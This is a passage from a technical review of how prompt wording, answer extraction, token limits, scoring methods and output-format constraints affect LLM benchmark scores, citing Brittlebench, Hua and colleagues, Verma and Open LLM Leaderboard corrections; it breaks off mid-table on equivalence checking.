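A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, a figure that excludes the commercial models. It counts even a swap between two neighbours, so the rank correlations are more informative. With no solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, roughly the effect of one swap between neighbours, and 0.63 for added line breaks, roughly the effect of moving one model three places.

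On HumanEval, changing words in the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied damaged words from the prompt into its programs and wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run. These are real failures, but a task with a broken variable name is arguably a different task. On GSM8K, padding the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while adding context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

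Step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce the effect of word changes. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of word change, accuracy fell by 2.8 points when the model answered directly and by 2.4 points when it reasoned first.

### Separating hard questions from unstable ones

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's marks into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts under which the model answers question $i$ correctly, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these shares over all $N$ questions, then:

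$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}, \qquad V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2, \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the average mark differs between questions, so it is large when the model always solves some questions and never solves others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much marks for the same question differ between prompts. The term $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance within question $i$. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total variance.

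Suppose a model answers four questions under three templates:

| Question | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average mark | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Half of the twelve marks are 1, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 1/4$. The average variance within a question is $(0 + 2/9 + 2/9 + 0)/4 = 1/9$. The remaining 5/36 is the variance between the questions' average marks. The brittleness score is therefore $(1/9)/(1/4) = 4/9$, or 44%.

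The three scores alone show no sensitivity to wording, because template 3 gains question 3 but loses question 2. The brittleness score detects these changes but doesn't show whether they cancel. If template 3 had lost question 2 without gaining question 3, the variance within questions would also include a real drop in the score. An evaluator therefore needs both the brittleness score and the spread of the template scores.

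In Brittlebench, variation between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the total variation in scores for most open-weight models and more than 25% for the two commercial models. On MMLU and GPQA, the share was over half. These shares depend on which prompt changes were selected, and harsher changes would raise them. They also don't measure how much accuracy a model loses.

The experiment has other limits. It used one run per prompt, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ includes chance differences between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of wording. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which helps explain why it scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the original questions. Newer models have replaced both commercial models.

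The grading may also have marked responses wrong when it could not extract an answer, which could explain some of the measured brittleness. On multiple-choice questions, the extractor accepted only a letter inside an `<answer>` tag. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score over 20%. A result this low suggests that the extractor found no answer in many responses. Extraction may also have failed on GSM8K, where Qwen3-32B scored only 65% on the original questions, although the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 93% in Verma's test.

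### The case that graders cause much of the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues make this objection to prompt-sensitivity research in general. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requests for an answer.

They then compared rule-based scoring with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points.

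Model rankings also became more stable. The table below shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different templates, using the same models for both scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rule-based scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
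| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the model judge made almost no difference because the rule-based grader already normalised expressions and used SymPy to check equivalence. This suggests that an evaluator needs a grader that recognises correct answers in different forms, but not necessarily a language model. SimpleQA, the sixth benchmark, had no rule-based grader, and its average correlation across templates was 0.81 with the model judge.

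In the multiple-choice comparison, the rule-based method used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than the model's response. Switching to the judge therefore changed how the model answered as well as how it was graded, so this was not strictly re-scoring. Some rankings also remained unstable despite the improvement. Even with the judge, the correlation on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.50, although it rose to 0.90 when the comparison included three commercial models.

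Two figures in the paper can't both be right. The text gives Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge under the model judge a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The paper's table of results gives standard deviations of 0.0046 and 0.0048 with two different judges, so the standard deviation in the text is more credible than the range.

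### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has little effect on whether an answer is correct, while Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance to the prompt. Hua's human check lets readers compare these results on the same scale.

For each benchmark, human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The paper uses Fleiss' κ to measure how closely the marks agreed across templates. A value of 1 means every question kept the same mark under all the templates.

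With $n$ templates, the share of variance within questions follows directly from κ:

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In the example with four questions, κ is 1/3 and $n$ is 3, which again gives 4/9. Applying the formula to Hua's human marks gives these results:

| Benchmark | Model | κ | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates | Share of variance within questions |
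|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 88% | 19% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 68% | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 0.77 | 86% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 0.73 | 80% | 25% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.73 | 66% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 0.67 | 52% | 30% |

These shares are below Brittlebench's figure of roughly half for most open-weight models. Still, almost a third of the MATH questions were marked correct under some templates and incorrect under others, even with humans checking the answers, and so were nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Hua's conclusion that correctness hardly varies across templates is therefore hard to accept, although each row covers only 50 questions and one model.

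A model's average score can still be steady when its answers to quite a few individual questions change. Gemma-2 scored about 90% on ARC-Challenge, so the total variance of its marks was about $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and 22% of that is about 0.02. If changes on different questions are independent, the score on 1,000 questions will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02/1000}$, or about 0.45 percentage points. Hua and colleagues measured 0.46 and 0.48 points.

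The studies also changed different things. Hua and colleagues paraphrased the template and left the questions intact, while the largest losses in Brittlebench came from typos and padding. Brittlebench also found that paraphrasing changed scores only slightly for every model except GPT-5. The disagreement is over how much of the loss from typos and padding would remain with a better extractor. Re-scoring Brittlebench's responses with a model judge would help settle this.

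### Wording, chance and repeated attempts

Neither study shows how often an answer would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Faghih and colleagues tested this with four models on questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each model answered every question in seven wordings, five times per wording, with some randomness in its choice of words.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, marks differed more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's marks differed in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings and 6.6% of comparisons between repeated runs. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so its marks had little room to change. Wording therefore has an effect beyond chance, but a study that runs each prompt only once will exaggerate that effect.

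Faghih and colleagues' main experiment covered more than 20 models. On GSM8K and the MATH-500 subset of MATH, the median model solved 20–24% of the questions under some wordings but not others. A symbolic grader checked the mathematical answers, so poor equivalence checking probably doesn't explain most of these changes. The MATH-500 result is based on only 106 questions, because they kept just those with at least five valid wordings.

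These differences matter most when a user makes several attempts. If $A$ is the chance that a model answers a question correctly under a randomly chosen wording, then the chances of at least one success in $k$ attempts and of success in all $k$ are:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}[1-(1-A)^k], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}[A^k]$$

In the example with four questions, $A$ is 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average is 50%, but with two attempts per question, the average chance of at least one success is 61%, and the average chance of two successes is 39%. A model that always solved two of the questions and never the other two would score 50% on both measures.

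Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average scores were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model ranked higher when all five attempts had to succeed, and the other ranked higher when one success was enough. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical averages, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on the first measure and 9.3 points behind on the second. The more useful measure depends on the application. One success may be enough for someone who can recognise a good answer and try again, but an automated system may have to be right every time.

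Newer models also have trouble with consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy. The prompts came in families of four, made up of an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

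Part of this drop is arithmetic. If each attempt has a 97% chance of success, four independent attempts all succeed only 89% of the time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the variants can change the objects or layout as well as the words, so the benchmark tests more than wording. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. The results show that strong models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks, but they provide little evidence about how rewording affects a written mathematics problem.

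### How many templates to run, and which ones

About a dozen prompt templates is a sensible default. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave similar results to more than 100 on ARC-Challenge, the only benchmark for which they report this check.

The number of templates needed also depends on how much scores vary between them. The choice of templates adds uncertainty to the mean score, roughly equal to the standard deviation of the template scores divided by the square root of the number of templates. With 12 templates, this uncertainty is about 0.3 points if the standard deviation is one point and about 1.4 points if it is five. In the second case, an evaluator who wants to compare two close models needs more templates.

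Three templates can reveal a serious problem, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half with three templates and a fifth with 12. The gap between the best and worst score also grows as the evaluator adds templates. It averages 1.7 standard deviations with three templates, 3.3 with 12 and 5.0 with 100, so a report that gives the range should also give the number of templates.

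When the number of responses is limited, adding questions may help more than adding templates. Suppose an evaluator can collect 1,200 responses from a model that scores about 50%, a quarter of the variance lies within questions, and the templates have similar average scores. Running 12 templates on the same 100 questions gives a typical sampling error of 4.4 points in the overall score. Using 1,200 questions once each, with a randomly chosen template for each, reduces the error to 1.4 points. Running every template on the same questions is still better for comparing the templates with each other.

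The templates should represent the prompts that the model will receive in use. One way to choose them is to write many plausible templates and draw a dozen at random before seeing any scores. The templates should differ in their instructions, their layout and where they place the question, and every model should receive the same set. Typos and strange padding are worth testing too, but in a separate stress test, so that a few unusual prompts don't dominate the average.

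Multiple-choice tests should also vary the order of the options. Kamal and colleagues measured how often models from four families gave their most common answer across several versions of the same question. On objective questions, this consistency was 0.938 for paraphrases, 0.873 for changes in layout, 0.827 for new option labels and only 0.485 for changes in the order of the options. Before calculating consistency, an evaluator has to translate each chosen letter back to the option it stood for. Otherwise a model that always picks the same option will look inconsistent whenever that option moves. In their account of normalisation, Kamal and colleagues describe this step for new labels but not for reordered options, so the 0.485 may exaggerate the effect of reordering.

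Trying many templates and reporting only the best score is risky. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts with three small models on random samples from GSM8K and MMLU. With 200 questions per sample, the average rank correlation between samples ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and benchmark, but two samples agreed on the best prompt in at most 30% of comparisons. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones depended heavily on which questions were sampled.

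The highest score is also likely to be partly luck. If 20 templates are equally good and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. An evaluator who needs a single template should choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of

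$$\bar{s} - z\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the prompt's average score over $K$ samples of questions, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$ sets the penalty for variation. They used $z = 1$ and tested each choice on a sample that had played no part in the selection. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the rule raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2% with samples of 50 questions, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% with samples of 100. With only five samples in each test, these results are too noisy to show that the rule works better than choosing the highest average.

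## Finding the answer in the response

A new prompt template can lower a score even if the model solves just as many problems, because the model may end its responses in a way that the extractor doesn't recognise. If the extractor doesn't find the format specified in the prompt, it tries other text patterns, called fallbacks, in a fixed order.

For GSM8K, the extractor in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) first looks for the number after `####`, the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions. It then tries a boxed answer, the phrase "the answer is" and the last number.

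The order matters because different patterns can find different answers in the same response. Suppose a model answers the series problem with this text: "The first term is 4/729 and the ratio is 2/3, so the sum is (4/729)/(1 - 2/3) = 4/243. Final answer: 4/243, or about 0.0165."

| Extraction rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Contents of the last `\boxed{}` | nothing |
| First number after "the sum is" | `4/729`, the first term |
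| Everything after "Final answer:" | `4/243, or about 0.0165.`, which needs trimming |
| First number after "Final answer:" | `4/243`, the correct answer |
| Last number in the response | `0.0165`, a rounded value |

The last-number rule finds a number in almost any response to a mathematics problem, which can make an extractor look more reliable than it is. In the GSM8K experiment, the extractor failed to return a number for fewer than 0.1% of responses, but the number it returned may not have been the model's final answer. On MATH, most extraction failures came from responses with no boxed answer, and few came from errors in reading the mathematics.

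Small programming mistakes can also make the extractor return the wrong answer. A pattern that reads from `\boxed{` to the next closing brace works for `\boxed{18}` but returns `\frac{4` from `\boxed{\frac{4}{243}}`. The extractor has to count opening and closing braces to find where the box ends.

### Several candidates, or none

Many extractors take the last match because a model may correct itself. This rule works for "4/81 is wrong; the sum is 4/243", but it loses part of the answer if the model puts each root of an equation in a separate box. When the question asks for several values, the extractor should collect all the boxes in the final statement.

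Searching the whole response for the reference answer would avoid some of these problems, but it would also accept wrong answers. *The Format Tax* includes a response that mentioned the reference answer, −2, but then gave 1 as its final answer. The rule-based grader marked it correct.

The extractor also has to search for the answer where the prompt tells the model to put it. In one cybersecurity test that Berriche and colleagues audited, the prompt asked for the answer on the final line, but the extractor took the last match anywhere in the response.

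If the extractor finds no answer, the evaluator can mark the response wrong, leave it out of the score or pick an answer at random. Suppose a model responds to 100 questions with four options each. The extractor finds 72 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and no answer in the other ten responses. Marking those ten wrong gives a score of 72%, leaving them out gives 80%, and picking answers at random gives 74.5% on average.

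Published evaluations handle unreadable responses differently. *ABCD* (2026) replaces them with a random answer, while *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, including empty responses and refusals. Excluding them had little effect in that study because only 71 of 102,048 responses were unreadable, but in general it rewards a model for failing to answer difficult questions.

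An unreadable response can even count as correct. A test by Verma included requests for which the right response was to call no software tool. One reasoning model wrote its tool calls in a format the parser couldn't read, and it appeared to correctly make no calls in 97.5% of these cases. Verma attributed the result to the parser and excluded the model from the comparison.

Some evaluators use a language model to extract answers, which can recognise unexpected wording but can also copy the wrong answer. *LogicSkills* (2026) tested extraction separately from whether the answers were correct. GPT-4o compared 100 extracted answers with the original responses, and a person reviewed every case it flagged and ten that it did not. The estimated extraction accuracy was 98–99%, although the person would have missed most errors that GPT-4o had not flagged.

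### Why three rules gave three scores

Verma's three extraction rules produced scores that differed by up to 36 points on the same stored GSM8K responses. Qwen3-8B had generated these responses without random sampling and with a limit of 512 tokens.

| Rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose search for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

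The `####` rule missed answers when the response continued after the marker or gave its final value later. The last-number rule found some of these answers, which explains its 33 extra correct answers. But it would wrongly extract 2 from a response that ends "She earns $18 in 2 days".

The loose rule did worst because its extra patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. If a response contains "16 - 7 = 9" and then multiplies 9 by 2, a search for an equals sign can return 9 instead of 18. The rule then records 9 and never falls back to taking the last number.

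Verma did not compare the three sets of marks with a human reading of all the responses, so the experiment doesn't show that the last-number rule is the most accurate. The highest score could include responses wrongly marked correct.

### Responses that reach the length limit

Even a perfect extractor can't find an answer that the model had no room to write. Evaluation software sets a maximum number of tokens per response, and generation stops when the model reaches it. Verma tested seven limits with Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 questions:

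| Maximum tokens | Accuracy | Responses that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score at 512 tokens is higher than any of the three scores in the extraction experiment, which used the same model and limit. The two experiments probably differed in their prompts or extraction rules, so their scores are not directly comparable.

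A response that reaches the token limit can still be marked correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% were marked correct, so at least 10.7% of all responses reached the limit and were still marked correct. In those cases, either the answer came before the cutoff or the extractor found a matching number in the working.

The second explanation is more likely in another of Verma's runs, in which Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before its answer. The reasoning used up the 256-token limit, and the average length of the final answer was zero. Accuracy was still 8.4%, so the extractor must have taken numbers from the unfinished reasoning. Evaluators should record whether each response reached the limit, even when the extractor finds an answer.

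Raising the token limit helps only while the limit is still cutting responses off. On 512 of the questions, going from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong. On the full set, going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven answers and corrected none. The higher limit lengthened the average response only slightly, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

Verma recommends testing higher limits on a separate set of questions until almost no responses reach the limit and the score stops improving. The evaluator should repeat this for each combination of model and benchmark, because a limit that suits short word problems may be far too low for a reasoning model on olympiad problems.

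### Two ways to score multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid extraction problems, since the answer is a single letter. There are two common ways to find out which letter a model chooses.

Evaluators can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. The first uses token probabilities, which a language model gives to every possible next token. The prompt ends in "Answer:", and the evaluator picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write a response. In the second method, the model writes a response and an extractor finds the letter in it.

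The two methods can disagree when the model would not start its response with an answer letter. Suppose the most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 70%, while B has 4% and C has 3%. Probability scoring records B. If the model writes a full response, it may work through the problem and end with "The correct answer is C".

Verma used 1,000 MMLU questions to compare four scoring set-ups on a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. Some prompts used a chat template, which adds markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

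| Prompt and scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat template, no solved examples, letter extracted from the response | 77.20% |
| Chat template, five solved examples, letter extracted from the response | 75.20% |
| Plain prompt, five solved examples, probabilities of the options | 75.80% |
| Chat template, probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply | 21.10% |

The last method assumed that the reply would begin with the answer letter, but replies under the chat template did not reliably do so. Random guessing would score 25%, so 21.10% is almost useless as a measure of the model's knowledge. Probability scoring worked well with the plain prompt, so the problem was the combination of method and template.

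Probability scoring with a chat template and reading the response produced scores that differed by 56 points for the Qwen model, 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. Verma did not establish why the gaps differed. Because they vary this much, evaluators can't correct for them by adding a fixed number of points and need to check a few responses from each model family.

The order of the solved examples can also change the score. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders, and its scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The experiment covers one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it doesn't show how common such large effects are.

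Extracting a letter from written responses has its own failures. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often text patterns found no answer in responses from many models. These are some of the failure rates:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 83.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 8.1% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 25.2% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
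| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

If responses that the extractor can't read count as wrong, Llama 3 3B can score at most 52.6% on MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 4B at most 96.7%. The failure rate also changes with the benchmark. An extractor that works for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge misses a quarter of the model's responses on GPQA.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared token probabilities, text patterns and model extractors with human readers. The traditional methods often underestimated the tested models' performance, and the model extractors made systematic errors. The paper also describes a trade-off between prompting for a strict answer format, which makes extraction easier, and allowing free text, which gives the model more room to reason.

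### Two corrections to the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard had trouble with both multiple-choice scoring and answer extraction. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA models scored much lower on its version of MMLU than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three different implementations of the benchmark.

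The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford, required the model to generate the correct letter, so any other word counted as wrong. The leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. It compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. via hexokinase".

A whole answer contains several tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs:

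$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Every extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. Some evaluators divide by $T$ to compensate, which can also change the selected option.

| Model | Original program | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
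| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The Harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the other two programs ranked LLaMA-65B higher. It also gave the weak GPT-NeoX-20B a higher score than the other programs did, and gave the stronger models lower scores. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring method may not explain all of the difference in scores. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began updating the leaderboard.

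The second correction, in February 2025, was to re-evaluate 3,751 models on the leaderboard's 1,324 mathematics problems. The prompt showed five solved examples, and responses had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old grader extracted nothing from "So it's \frac{1}{9}" or "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars", although a human reader can easily see the answers.

Other correct answers were still marked wrong after extraction. The old grader couldn't parse "100%" or a matrix, and it reduced the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ to the number 0. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify, which could parse all of these answers.

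On average, each model gained 4.66 points, or 61 more correct answers. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points and prealgebra scores by 6.93, probably because answers in those subjects are often sets or matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points on one of these subjects. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, so the old grader had badly underrated them as well as the DeepSeek models.

In the new mathematics ranking, Nvidia's AceMath models were at the top, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face changed both extraction and equivalence checking, so the total gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

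Naming the evaluation software did not always make results reproducible. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the public Harness on an AceMath model, could not match the leaderboard's score, and asked for the exact software version and settings. The user's run used four solved examples, one fewer than Hugging Face described, though that may not explain the difference in scores.

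Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard and lists it as an archived project on its *OpenEvals* page. By 14 March 2025, burtenshaw was recommending replacements in a post on the company's website.

### Whether a strict format makes reasoning worse

Evaluators can make answers easier to extract by requiring a strict format such as JSON, which stores information in named fields that software can read, as in `{"reasoning": "...", "answer": "4/243"}`. They can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

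*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) raised the concern that strict formats make models reason worse. It compared enforced JSON, a format instruction in the prompt, and free responses that a second step converted to the required format. Strict formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks but could raise them on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis task, with enforced JSON. Converting free responses afterwards gave almost the same scores as leaving them unconverted.

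Later studies tested whether requesting a format or enforcing it causes the loss. *The Format Tax* tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on MATH, GPQA and logic puzzles. When the prompt only requested a format, the average loss for the six open-weight models ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent commercial models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average, and an older one, GPT-5-nano, lost 5.2.

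Enforcing the format usually added little to the loss. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already showed it when the prompt only requested the format. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, losing 59.4 points on MATH with enforced XML because it often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

The apparent loss on MATH averaged 10.1 points with rule-based grading and 6.6 points with a model judge, so about a third of it came from answers the rules missed. The judge accepted 10.5% of Markdown responses after the rules had rejected them, compared with 3.3% of free responses.

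Verma reached nearly the opposite conclusion about enforcement in a test with 200 GSM8K questions and five runs per condition:

| Model | Free response | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON helped two of the models, but enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by another 25.3 points. *The Format Tax* did not test that model. Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, and enforcement lowered its score only slightly in Verma's test. Requesting JSON raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K but lowered it by about nine points on the harder MATH problems. Both results could be right for the tasks and prompts used.

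Verma's first attempt at this test also shows that a length limit can look like a format effect. Qwen3-8B normally scores above 90%, but it scored only 27.2% in the free-response condition. Its reasoning mode was still on, and many responses reached the token limit before giving an answer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that many earlier comparisons changed the prompt or the expected format along with the enforcement. They prove that enforcement can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, $x$ the prompt and $R$ the reasoning. At step $t$ of writing $Y^*$, let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the format allows. Then:

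$$P_{\text{enforced}}(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

The inequality holds because every $Z_t$ is at most 1. Blocking the forbidden tokens redistributes their probability among the allowed ones, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same.

The proof treats one string as the only correct answer, which matters when several forms are equivalent. Suppose that after reasoning about the marble question, a model would write `0.5` with a probability of 80%, `1/2` with 5% and `1/3` with 15%. If the format allows only fractions, enforcing it raises the chance of `1/2` from 5% to 25%, so the expected score rises if the grader accepts only fractions. If the grader also accepts decimals, enforcement lowers the expected score from 85% to 25%.

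Nguyen and colleagues also tested the idea on a task that asks for the last letters of several names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a second model extracted the answers from the same reasoning with and without constraints. The constraints raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. They ruled out some invalid answers as well as bad formatting, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of format alone. The proof doesn't cover cases where the format also restricts the reasoning, as when a model has to write its working inside a JSON field.

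These results support letting the model reason freely before it must follow a strict format. In *The Format Tax*, converting free responses to the required format in a second step significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Reasoning in a separate block before the formatted answer improved results in 43 comparisons but worsened them in 11. The second step requires another model call, and the conversion can introduce errors.

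None of these experiments measured the effect of asking for one boxed answer at the end of an otherwise free response. That instruction interferes with the working much less than a full JSON structure does, so its effect is probably smaller. Evaluators can check this by reading responses produced with and without the instruction.

A valid format also doesn't show that the answer is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce a wrong answer in a valid structure. In Verma's tool-calling test, enforcing the format raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were valid from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

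### A procedure for extraction

The evaluator can start by running a small set of practice questions without a format instruction and checking how each model ends its responses. If most mathematics responses use `\boxed{}`, the prompt should ask for that. If models use different formats, one shared extractor should accept all the common ones, because separate extractors could be more lenient to some models than to others.

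The same practice run can set the length limit. The evaluator raises it until almost no responses reach it, and then tests the extractor on difficult endings before grading the benchmark. For the series problem, the test cases could include these:

| Response ends in | What the extractor should return |
|---|---|
| `\boxed{\frac{4}{243}}` | the whole fraction |
| "Final answer: 4/243, or about 0.0165" | `4/243` |
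| `\boxed{4/81}`, then "Correction:" and `\boxed{4/243}` | `4/243` |
| "The answer is 4/243 or 4/81" | both values, with a note that there are several |
| "The first term is 4/729, so", at the token limit | no answer, with a note that the response reached the limit |
| "I cannot determine the sum" | no answer |

Fallbacks should run from the most specific pattern to the least specific, and the extractor should record which one it used. The evaluator can then read a sample of the answers each fallback extracted. If the last-number rule often returns intermediate results, it is better to remove the rule and count those responses as unreadable.

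The report should include the extraction code, the length limit and the number of responses that failed for each reason. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) does something similar for models that grade other models' work, giving the length limit, the share of responses that reached it, the extraction failure rate and the causes of failure. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the record might look like this:

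| Outcome of extraction | Responses |
|---|---|
| Answer in the requested format | 968 |
| Answer found by a fallback | 21 |
| No answer before the length limit | 7 |
| Finished response with no readable answer | 4 |

If 702 of the extracted answers are correct and the evaluator marks unreadable responses wrong, the score is 70.2%. If all 11 unreadable responses contained the right answer or would have reached it, the score would be 71.3%. With 150 unreadable responses, the possible scores would span 15 points, and the evaluator should repair the extractor or raise the length limit before comparing models.

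## Checking mathematical equivalence with rules and computer algebra

Once the extractor returns an answer, the grader compares it with the reference answer. The simplest graders compare text, and stronger ones evaluate the answers numerically or use algebra. The table below shows which methods can match each of five pairs of equal answers if the code is correct.

| Response | Reference answer | Exact text | Normalised text | Numbers | Algebra |
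|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `0.25` | `\frac{1}{4}` | no | rarely | yes | yes |
| `2\sqrt{2}` | `\sqrt{8}` | no | no | yes | yes |
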